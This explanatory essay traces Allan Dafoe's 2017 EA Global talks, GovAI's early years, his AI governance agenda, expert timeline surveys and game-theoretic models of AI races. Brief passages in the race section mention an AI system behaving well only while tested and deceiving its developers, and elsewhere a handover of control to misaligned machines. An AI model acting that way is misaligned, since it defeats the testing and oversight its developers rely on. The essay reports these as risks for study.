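# Allan Dafoe's EA Global talks and the beginnings of AI governance as a field

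## Which talks did Allan Dafoe give, and what field did he want to start?

In 2017 Allan Dafoe gave two talks at EA Global, the conference series of the effective altruism movement, in which he argued that the politics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needed its own research field. Dafoe, a political scientist, was then an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects. He had begun as a scholar of war and turned to the politics of AI in about 2016. His earlier research, according to Lawfare's biography, *Allan Dafoe*, covered the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another), reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for establishing causes.

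The field is now called AI governance, the study and practice of how people make decisions about AI, and of the norms and institutions that would help them decide well. Dafoe later took a post at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI, and published a long research agenda in 2018. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind.

Dafoe's audience in 2017 came mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and to act on it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2017) says the conferences are mostly for people who already know the movement's core ideas and are acting on them, for instance in their choice of career. Many of them also took existential risk seriously, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term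 potential. A related view, longtermism, holds that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Someone who accepts it may give a small chance of extinction priority over a much more likely harm from which humanity would recover. This largely explains why superhuman AI came up at conferences that also discussed basic income. AI was still a minority interest there, and as late as 2018, Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* described work on its risks as a fairly small part of what effective altruists did.

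### The talks on record

Dafoe gave the first talk, "The AI Revolution and International Politics", at EA Global Boston, which ran from 2 to 4 June 2017 at Harvard's Science Center. In their announcement, *Save the date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco*, the organisers promised speakers on policy and science and some thought about "speculative topics". The suggested themes included coordination failures and machine learning. The recording of Dafoe's talk lasts about 35 minutes and has a full transcript.

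Dafoe gave the second talk, "Preparing for AI: Risks and Opportunities", at EA Global London, which ran from 3 to 5 November 2017 at Imperial College. The *November 2017 EA Newsletter* put attendance at over 500. The recording lasts about 32 minutes. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the talk has a two-sentence description and a note that nobody has yet transcribed it, so most readers have had to rely on the Boston talk for both. In his list *Select Recorded Talks*, Dafoe gives the London talk the plainer title "AI Governance" and recommends the Boston one as slightly more introductory.

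Dafoe's list of talks includes no later one at EA Global, though the list is only a selection. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) counted six talks by its team at that year's EA Global conferences but did not name the speakers. GovAI (2019) named some speakers: Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Brian Tse in San Francisco, Markus Anderljung at a community-run event in the Nordic countries, and Ben Garfinkel in London. Dafoe is not among them. He may have spoken in 2018 without being recorded, but there is no positive evidence that he did.

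There is a recorded talk from 2019, at a different event. Dafoe (2019), in *AI strategy, policy, and governance*, spoke for 22 minutes on 5 January at the Beneficial AGI conference in Puerto Rico. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

Dafoe also spoke to audiences outside effective altruism. A week before the London conference, he presented the research agenda to international relations scholars (Oxford Talks notice, *The Global Politics of the AI Revolution*, 2017). He presented similar material to machine-learning researchers the same year and to a security-studies centre at Stanford in January 2018.

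### The field in the 2018 agenda

The field's name took a while to settle. In Boston, Dafoe (2017) mostly spoke of "AI strategy" and treated governance as one topic within it, alongside arms races and economic competition. The abstract of the Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, used "AI governance" both for the whole problem and for the last of its three parts. Dafoe's agenda, *AI Governance*, was first drafted in July 2017, a month after Boston, and version 1.0 was published in August 2018. By then, the phrase covered the whole field, and the last part had become "ideal governance".

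Dafoe defines the AI governance problem there as working out which norms, policies and institutions, worldwide, would make people most likely to develop and use advanced AI for good. Advanced AI means systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He compares the field with AI safety, the technical work on building AI systems that do what their developers intend. Both aim at beneficial AI, but governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. In his account, governance aims to make it more likely that those people have the goals, incentives, time, training and organisational support to do so for humanity's benefit. It would be a governance failure, for example, if a lab had an excellent safety technique but skipped it because a rival was three months behind.

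Dafoe asks the reader to imagine that, a year from now, a leading lab concludes that a big push would bring superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic domains such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capability will come first, how hard it will be to make safe, or what plan for deploying it would turn out well for the world. He wanted people to prepare for that moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

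He divides the work into three clusters and explains them by comparison with building a new city.

- **Technical landscape.** The city's planners need to know the price and strength of steel. AI governance researchers likewise need to know what AI could do, how fast it might improve given computing power, talent and data, and what safety would cost. One question here has direct political use: can outsiders observe whether a system is safe? An agreement between rivals would depend on it.
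- **AI politics.** Developers, residents and businesses want different things from the city and can end up hurting one another. The counterparts are firms, governments, publics and researchers. Dafoe asks whether surveillance will make totalitarian states sturdier, whether governments will take over AI research, and what could start an international race or stop one.
- **AI ideal governance.** Someone has to draw the master plan. What would people cooperate to build if they could, which values should it serve, and what would assure powerful parties that it suits them too?

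The agenda gives AI safety its own chapter within the technical landscape, so it treats safety both as a separate field related to governance and as part of what governance researchers study. This overlap makes some sense, since a governance researcher needs to know how long safety testing takes, even if they can't do it themselves.

Four sources of catastrophe motivate the agenda: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, and value erosion, in which people gradually give up things they care about because competition penalises whoever keeps them. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them, across borders and generations. He concludes from this that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks.

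"Necessary" is easier to accept than "sufficient", which depends heavily on the qualifier "plausibly". Institutions can give safety researchers time and money. If those did not solve the technical problem, the only institutional remedy left would be not to build the systems, and Dafoe had told the Boston audience that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible.

The agenda is also narrower than its title suggests, because it concentrates on extreme risks. Dafoe writes in the preface that he chose this focus because he is addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including effective altruists. He adds that this does not necessarily mean extreme risks are likely, or even the most important. Dafoe defines "transformative AI" more broadly than the funder Open Philanthropy, which had used the term for systems that bring a change on the scale of the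 industrial revolution. His definition covers AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He explains in a footnote that a broader definition lets the field learn from the larger conversation about AI, but may draw attention away from the gravest effects.

The slides for Dafoe's Puerto Rico talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, add policy as a fourth part of the scheme. He describes policy as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example was the windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. He also separated two meanings of governance that the agenda had not distinguished. In the descriptive sense, governance is whatever processes people use to make and carry out decisions, while in the normative sense it is a good set of such processes, usually effective,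 legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The list of political challenges now included privacy, fairness and accountability, which are standard topics in AI ethics, alongside nuclear stability.

One slide in that talk, a quotation from the physicist Leo Szilard, shows Dafoe's outlook better than the diagrams do. Szilard was describing a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Dafoe called Fermi's attitude scientific conservatism and Szilard's policy conservatism. Researchers need policy conservatism to justify a field that studies machines nobody has built yet, and they need some scientific conservatism to avoid exaggerating their claims.

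### GovAI's first years

At the time of the Boston talk, Dafoe was helping to build a group at FHI that his host called the "AI Politics and Policy Group". In 2018 the group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 5 full-time researchers. It had 7 core researchers in 2019 and 9 in 2020, when it also had a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators, according to GovAI (2020). Its output grew faster than its staff, from 9 academic publications in 2019 to 15 in 2020. The 2020 output also included an essay in which Dafoe explained how such research was supposed to do good.

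These are small numbers for a subject that Dafoe, in the 2018 and 2019 reports, called the most important global issue of the coming decades. Lack of interest was not holding the centre back, as its first fellowship, in the summer of 2019, drew over 250 applications and took 5 fellows. The talks helped direct people towards the field. In a May 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he advised would-be researchers to watch some of the EA Global talks and ask themselves where their comparative advantage lay.

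The money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, which awarded FHI £13.3 million for the whole institute, not just GovAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave GovAI $276,000. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund made a $250,000 grant, on which the centre worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The Leverhulme Trust and later the European Research Council also contributed. In the 2019 report, Dafoe thanked Open Philanthropy "especially". The field could grow this early because a few funders already thought extreme risks were worth studying, but this also made it dependent on their judgement.

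### Founder of what?

Dafoe founded GovAI, but it is harder to say whether he founded the field. The Lawfare biography describes his research more modestly, as "characterizing and building" AI governance.

Others worked on the subject before Dafoe. Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked with GovAI, gave a seminar on a social-science view of artificial general intelligence in July 2013. The same year, three FHI researchers published a mathematical model of an AI race, which Dafoe cites in the agenda. He also refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a "rich overview" of the field, and points to its chapters on decisive strategic advantage and on worlds with several competing powers. Dafoe then wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) with Bostrom and Flynn. The paper, whose first version dates from 2016, sets out what long-term AI policy should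 give extra weight to.

Open Philanthropy had been making grants on risks from advanced AI since about 2015, and its programme officer divided the work in much the same way. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, separated misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will respond to advanced AI. These categories correspond closely to "safety" and "governance".

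People outside effective altruism were working on related questions independently of Dafoe's agenda. Two days before the London conference opened, CNAS, a Washington think tank, held its *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017) on how AI might alter the balance of power and strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) covered warfare and human security for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, two months before the agenda came out. Legal and ethical scholarship on AI had its own community, and the speakers at Stanford HAI's *2019 Fall Conference* (2019), titled "AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance", included professors of law and economics. Dafoe's 2018 claim that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible" was therefore right only if he meant attention to its most extreme consequences.

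Dafoe mostly added organisation, along with the discipline of political science. Bostrom is a philosopher, and much of the early writing treated states and firms as abstract players. Dafoe brought a war scholar's questions about first strikes, reputation and verification, and a list of problems specific enough for a doctoral student to pick one. He had also seen what might deter such students. He reported in Boston that political science students took the subject seriously when he presented it, but that their discipline did not entirely support work on the future. Someone at Yale had asked how he would be empirical about it. A salaried post at GovAI let a researcher work on these problems anyway.

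## What did Dafoe argue in the 2017 talks?

Dafoe opened the Boston talk with his old subject, war, and asked which wars a research group should study if it wanted to prevent the most harm. Most wars are small civil wars, which come to mind first because they are in the news. But Dafoe showed charts in which the two world wars accounted for most of the deaths. Some of his colleagues believed that democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made great-power war obsolete. Dafoe agreed that the probability of such a war was very small, but he told the audience not to round it down to zero.

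No war has killed a billion people, so Dafoe then extrapolated from past wars, whose sizes come close to following a power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by about the same factor. If that factor is less than ten, the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths. For example, if it is three, wars ten times as deadly happen a third as often, so as a group they kill a little over three times as many people. The total grows again with each tenfold increase, up to the limit set by the number of people alive. If the factor were thirty, each step up would add only a third as many deaths as the one before, and small wars would matter most.

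Dafoe gave no factor, but he said that unless one makes an "extremely conservative" assumption, most of the harm from war comes from wars that kill a billion people or more. That claim depends entirely on extrapolating a pattern that holds up to tens of millions of deaths to wars unlike any on record, and only two wars are at the top of the recorded range. Even without extrapolation, the world wars account for most of the recorded deaths, so a group that ignored great powers would miss most of them.

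Only the weaker conclusion carries over to AI. The war example gives a reason to look at rare, extreme cases, but estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires other evidence, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to fit a curve to.

### Ten thousand trillion lives

Dafoe then counted people who do not exist yet. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives 100 years, there will be 10,000 trillion future lives (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16). Dafoe called this estimate "quite conservative". Cutting the risk of extinction by one ten-trillionth (10^-13) therefore saves 1,000 lives in expectation.

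The standard objection is that this reasoning proves too much. If a big enough prize makes any chance of winning it outweigh any ordinary good deed, then all the money should go to whoever makes the most extravagant claim. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The reasoning is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can measure a change of one ten-trillionth, or even tell whether a particular piece of work raised or lowered the risk.

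Dafoe anticipated some of this. He said the numbers were "more thinking heuristics" and shouldn't be taken too seriously, and that one should discount for uncertainty about the model. His case for working on AI also didn't depend on a tiny probability of disaster, because he went on to offer one of about 5%. But the objection still applies to the individual researcher. A 5% risk is large, but the chance that one political scientist's paper changes it may be very small, and Dafoe didn't estimate that chance.

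### The expert survey

Dafoe used the story of Lee Sedol to explain why people should expect superhuman AI. Lee, a Go champion, predicted that he would beat DeepMind's program AlphaGo in a near-landslide in 2016, then lost the first three games. Dafoe wanted humanity to have at least a few years' notice of its own "AlphaGo moment". Progress in Go had surprised him too. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled reassuring friends for years that there was still time because machines were worse than people at Go.

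His main evidence on timing was a survey he co-authored with four others, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017). In May and June 2016, they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of it arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061.

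Dafoe summarised this in Boston as a 10–20% chance within 10 to 20 years. He said the figure also seemed right to him on other grounds, and that it more than justified investing "a lot of resources" in thinking about the consequences.

The survey is a poor guide to a date because its answers depended so much on the wording of the question and where respondents had studied. When Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents a logically similar question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. But Dafoe only needed the probability to be more than negligible, and even the respondents asked about occupations gave a 10% chance within 20 years. In a footnote to the 2018 agenda,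 he acknowledged that the forecasts were not especially reliable, since the respondents were not experts at forecasting.

The 5% comes from a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 20% to an extremely good one. Dafoe remarked that "an industry" does not often give its own work a 5% chance of causing human extinction. His wording was a little loose, because extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and 82% of the respondents worked in academia rather than industry.

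According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and Katja Grace repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest. The respondents' answers about their own job are the most dated. Depending on where they had studied, they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers between about 2096 and 2140. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much earlier forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

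Other forecasters put the change much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047, assuming that most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that such AI exists. These dates are only about a decade earlier than the 2016 answer, even though this milestone is easier to reach.

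Recent experience counts against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In December 2024, for example, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. However, the AI Futures Project was surprised too. Less than three months before its November update, even its most aggressive model gave a probability of under 4% to the pace of progress that the project now thinks AI has brought about, and its new dates depend more on one report than on any other evidence. The evidence supports shorter timelines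 than the panel's, but it isn't strong enough to support a date as early as 2027 with any confidence.

### A lab on the verge

That report bears on the scenario in Dafoe's agenda of a leading lab 6 to 24 months from superhuman capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent months examining the AI company Anthropic with access to non-public data. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

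In 2018 Dafoe put AI research last on his list of strategic domains and qualified it with "potentially", but it has turned out to be the domain that most needs watching. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which falls inside Dafoe's window.

The match is not exact. METR measured a rate of progress, and other people turned that rate into a date. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The questions Dafoe attached to the scenario are still open, but readers no longer have to imagine the lab, as they did in 2018.

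### Harm from the AI of 2017

Dafoe had a second argument that did not depend on superhuman machines. In Boston he mostly set near-term problems aside for lack of time, saying that long-term issues often look like near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold". The published description of the London talk is closer to this second argument, but it mentions only that Dafoe discussed how AI would transform "employment, wealth, power, and world order" and how people could prepare. The details have to come from the slides he showed to machine-learning researchers in December 2017 and the interview with 80,000 Hours that he recorded just after the London talk.

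In the interview, Dafoe asked listeners to set aside superintelligence and suppose that algorithms and chips stopped improving, and that people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. He still saw four extreme risks in that scenario.

- **Jobs.** AI might cause mass unemployment and inequality. The slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, add the condition that AI substitutes for workers instead of complementing them.
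- **Oligopoly.** A company with many customers gets more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. Serving each extra customer also costs almost nothing. If a few firms can dominate world markets in this way, governments may turn to protectionism and each try to build up a national champion.
- **Surveillance and repression.** Cameras and algorithms could identify people by their faces or the way they walk, and pick out those likely to cause political trouble. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on the crowd, and autonomous weapons could remove that protection.
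- **Nuclear instability.** Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them all. Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors might find most of them. Hypersonic missiles would meanwhile leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

This was Dafoe's reply to people who thought superintelligence was many decades away. He also had a more general reply, listing on his slides three mistakes in thinking about an uncertain event: being too sure it will happen, being too sure it won't, and deciding there is no point in studying it because it is uncertain.

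The near-term argument relies on fewer assumptions but supports a weaker conclusion. Humanity could recover from mass unemployment or an oligopoly, so by Dafoe's method of counting future lives, these would rank far below extinction. Nuclear war and permanent dictatorship are better candidates for harm on that scale. The prediction about jobs has been slow to come true, even though AI is far more capable than it was in 2017. In October 2026, Todd noted that there had been no large effects on employment or GDP.

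### Three requirements for whoever builds it

After the Boston talk, an audience member asked what an AI governance board might look like, and whether it would be a panel of eminent experts or open to everyone. Dafoe said he had no prescription and would not answer, but he explained why the question was difficult. Many people regard the UN General Assembly as legitimate because every country has a vote, he said, but it is not very effective. Powerful states and firms may also reject an ideal design.

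He argued that any body developing advanced AI should have three things. The first was a constitution, an explicit text stating the body's purpose and committing it to the common good. The second was enough transparency for those affected, perhaps all the world's citizens, to see that it was building AI according to that text. The third was accountability, by which he meant a peaceful way to replace the leadership if things went wrong.

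Anthropic's arrangements in 2026 partly meet the first two. Its written safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, compared METR's published findings with the policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold, which is the kind of check Dafoe had in mind. But the company wrote the policy itself and had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Outside evaluation does less to meet Dafoe's third requirement, because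 an evaluator can publish a critical report but the company's own board keeps the power to replace the leadership.

### Garfinkel's doubts

A year after Dafoe's London talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in his group, gave a sceptical talk at the same conference. Garfinkel did not mention Dafoe, but he examined much the same case. He accepted that the long-run future matters most, that AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies ever, and that very few people were working on its long-term risks. But he doubted the inference from "AI will change everything" to "working on AI is a good way to improve the future". His example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. The stakes are enormous, but it is hard to think of anything he could have done that would have a foreseeably good effect today.

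In Dafoe's arithmetic, the 10,000 trillion lives are what is at stake, and the one ten-trillionth is the difference that somebody's work is supposed to make. The second figure is the weak point, because Dafoe picked it for illustration.

Garfinkel then considered three more specific arguments. On instability, he thought it plausible that AI would make war between great powers more likely, but said nobody had done enough research to know, and that even a fairly large war might not affect the distant future. He was more doubtful about lock-in, the idea that early decisions about AI could become permanent, because outside the major religions he could find few choices that had lasted for many centuries. On accidents, he objected that the published scenarios relied on a single system making a massive jump in ability and then pursuing a crudely stated goal. In machine learning, by contrast, researchers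 usually shape a system's behaviour while it gradually becomes more capable, and systems can learn things nobody knows how to specify, such as how to recognise a face.

He still favoured AI safety and governance, which he placed "head and shoulders above" most other areas because they were so neglected and at least had plausible routes to impact. He complained that the published arguments were thin.

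Later events have resolved some of these doubts. Garfinkel did not expect an irreversible handover of control to machines any time soon, and said that if it took a thousand years, people today could do little to shape it. METR's findings make a thousand years an unreasonable planning assumption. His scepticism about sudden jumps has held up better, since METR describes faster progress across one company's successive models, not a single system leaping ahead of the rest. The doubt about how much people can influence the outcome remains. Faster progress makes AI more urgent but leaves less time to act, and knowing the speed does not show which intervention would have a lasting good effect.

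Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He admitted to some drift himself, as his main worry had moved from accidents to instability. Dafoe is less open to this charge because he was already listing both near-term and long-term challenges in Boston, though he gave them different weight for different audiences.

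## Does Dafoe's argument about AI races hold?

The Boston talk's case for the new field also relied on a claim about time. Dafoe reported a conjecture about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. According to the conjecture, alignment is not very hard if developers can test the finished system thoroughly before deploying it, as drug companies do with a new drug. If they can't, it is almost impossible to know whether they have succeeded. The argument then runs as follows:

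1. With enough time for testing, developers can probably align an advanced AI system.
2. Without enough time, they almost certainly can't.
3. Developers who are racing one another have neither the time nor the incentive to test.
4. So the politics around developers matters as much as their technical work.

Dafoe called the conjecture plausible but gave no evidence for it. An audience member thought it too optimistic, since people have argued for thousands of years about what a good life is. Dafoe replied that the conjecture only concerned whether a single person who knows what they want could build a superintelligent machine to advance their interests. It leaves open whose values the machine should serve, how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and what people ought to want.

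The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because an AI system might behave well only while it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that a misaligned system able to deceive its developers might create a whole new class of problems. More time for ordinary testing would not help much against such a system, though more time for research into detecting deception might. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that extra time substantially improve the odds. It fails if alignment is easy enough to do in a hurry, or so hard that no realistic delay would help.

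Dafoe's 2025 version of the argument requires less of the technology. Suppose researchers solve 90% of alignment, so that they can trust their models only within certain limits. If countries coordinated, they could stay within those limits. Developers would still have to know where the limits were, which again requires testing.

### Racing to the precipice

The standard model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published four years before the talk. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success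 at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals this loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

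With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of only 0.5, it disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that information can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and to the same level if everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. They thought that real developers in 2013 were close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers today can follow one another's progress on public leaderboards. The result complicates the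 case for the transparency that Dafoe wanted in Boston, because publishing a lab's capabilities could intensify a race even if publishing its safety tests would calm one.

### How a race might end

In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe defined a technology race as a competition with large gains from relative advantage. Those gains tempt competitors to sacrifice safety, transparency, accountability and democracy for a better chance of winning. He thought it plausible that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but asked whether this held in general, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. The answer affects policy because, if close races are more dangerous, leading labs have a reason to stop their methods from spreading, which conflicts with the openness of science.

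Dafoe listed four ways to end a race, from least to most formal: norms, informal agreements, treaties and institutions. The weakest institution would only set safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger one would check compliance and authorise sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A still stronger one could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology, so that no great power had its own.

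Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate when:

- they see a strong common interest in it;
- they trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance means;
- they can verify it quickly;
- they would not lose much if the other side cheated;
- they have little to gain from cheating themselves.

Dafoe thought AI did badly on the last four. He saw hope in a shared fear of catastrophe and in relations between China and the West, which he described as more cooperative than those between rivals in other arms races. Those relations have since worsened, so more now depends on the shared fear of catastrophe.

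### Does competition reward safety?

A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected in the comments that competition often improves safety. People pay more for safe cars and baby products, and manufacturers advertise their safety. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but said this was because AI could harm third parties. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader argued, safety would not be a big problem.

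Dafoe replied that they were using the word "safety" differently. If safety helps a company win, competing companies will provide it. He meant safety beyond what helps a competitor win. In his account, competitive pressure is how much a little extra effort raises the chance of winning. There is little pressure in a lottery, or on someone hopelessly behind, but it can be intense between neck-and-neck rivals. He agreed that harm to third parties could make things much worse, but said people may sacrifice safety even when they bear all the risk themselves.

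His example was an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100, so its average winnings are b, the same as its cost. Every bid up to 100 therefore has an expected profit of zero, and neither rival can do better by changing strategy. Each bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. If they had agreed to toss a coin for it instead, each would have gained 50 on average.

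If the bids are months of testing given up or risks to the bidders' own lives, the auction shows that Dafoe was right about the mechanism. Competitors can waste what they value even if nobody outside the race suffers. But the reader was right about the scale, because rivals in the auction don't spend more, on average, than the prize is worth to them, whereas an AI developer could risk the lives of billions of people who have no share in the prize.

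How much safety work the market leaves undone is also an empirical question. Dafoe said in 2025 that AI assistants have to be fairly well aligned to sell. Researchers worried about advanced AI had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but he guessed that without any investment in safety, the market might have produced such techniques about two years later. He advised safety researchers to look for work that the market would not do in time, such as guarding against deception by future systems. This advice assumes only that the market will not do all the safety work in time, which is a narrower claim than that competition makes AI unsafe, and easier to defend.

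### When the rivals can wait

The auction takes place all at once, between equals, and neither bidder can cause a disaster that harms both. A later paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait until it knows more. A disaster harms both states.

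They found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, both avoid the most powerful version until they have mastered the technology. Cutting the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk of disaster, because both states would stop being careful.

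The paper also answers the agenda's question about close races, finding that a small lead is not always more dangerous than a large one. If enmity is high and the trailing state has technology good enough to win, it may gamble. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance more safely. If the trailing state is too weak to have a chance, or does not mind losing very much, catching up makes the race more dangerous. Lower enmity never raised the risk in the model, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

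Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. Their main results still held, which supports Dafoe's reply to the reader. They mention that over 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, while the US military was rapidly adopting new aircraft. The country bore these losses itself and accepted them in order to compete.

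None of this is evidence for the conjecture about testing time. In the basic model, time brings safety by assumption, since a state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then deploy it without risk. Stafford and colleagues got similar results without a perfectly safe stage, but even then a state that learns more can deploy the same capability more safely. These results give no reassurance to someone who thinks researchers will not learn to align superhuman AI in any realistic period.

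### Talking a race into existence

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that describing it this way could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to talk about AI that would promote cooperation. Dafoe cited their paper in the agenda, where he asked how far policymakers already thought in terms of a race.

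The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In the late 1950s, American experts believed they were in a desperate missile race with the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) treats this "missile gap" as an example of a mistaken rush for a military technology.

American politics now provides many examples that support the objection. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and provokes more investment. They also doubt that winning would bring as much as racers suppose, because AI has no finish line and its methods spread quickly. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering,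 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later.

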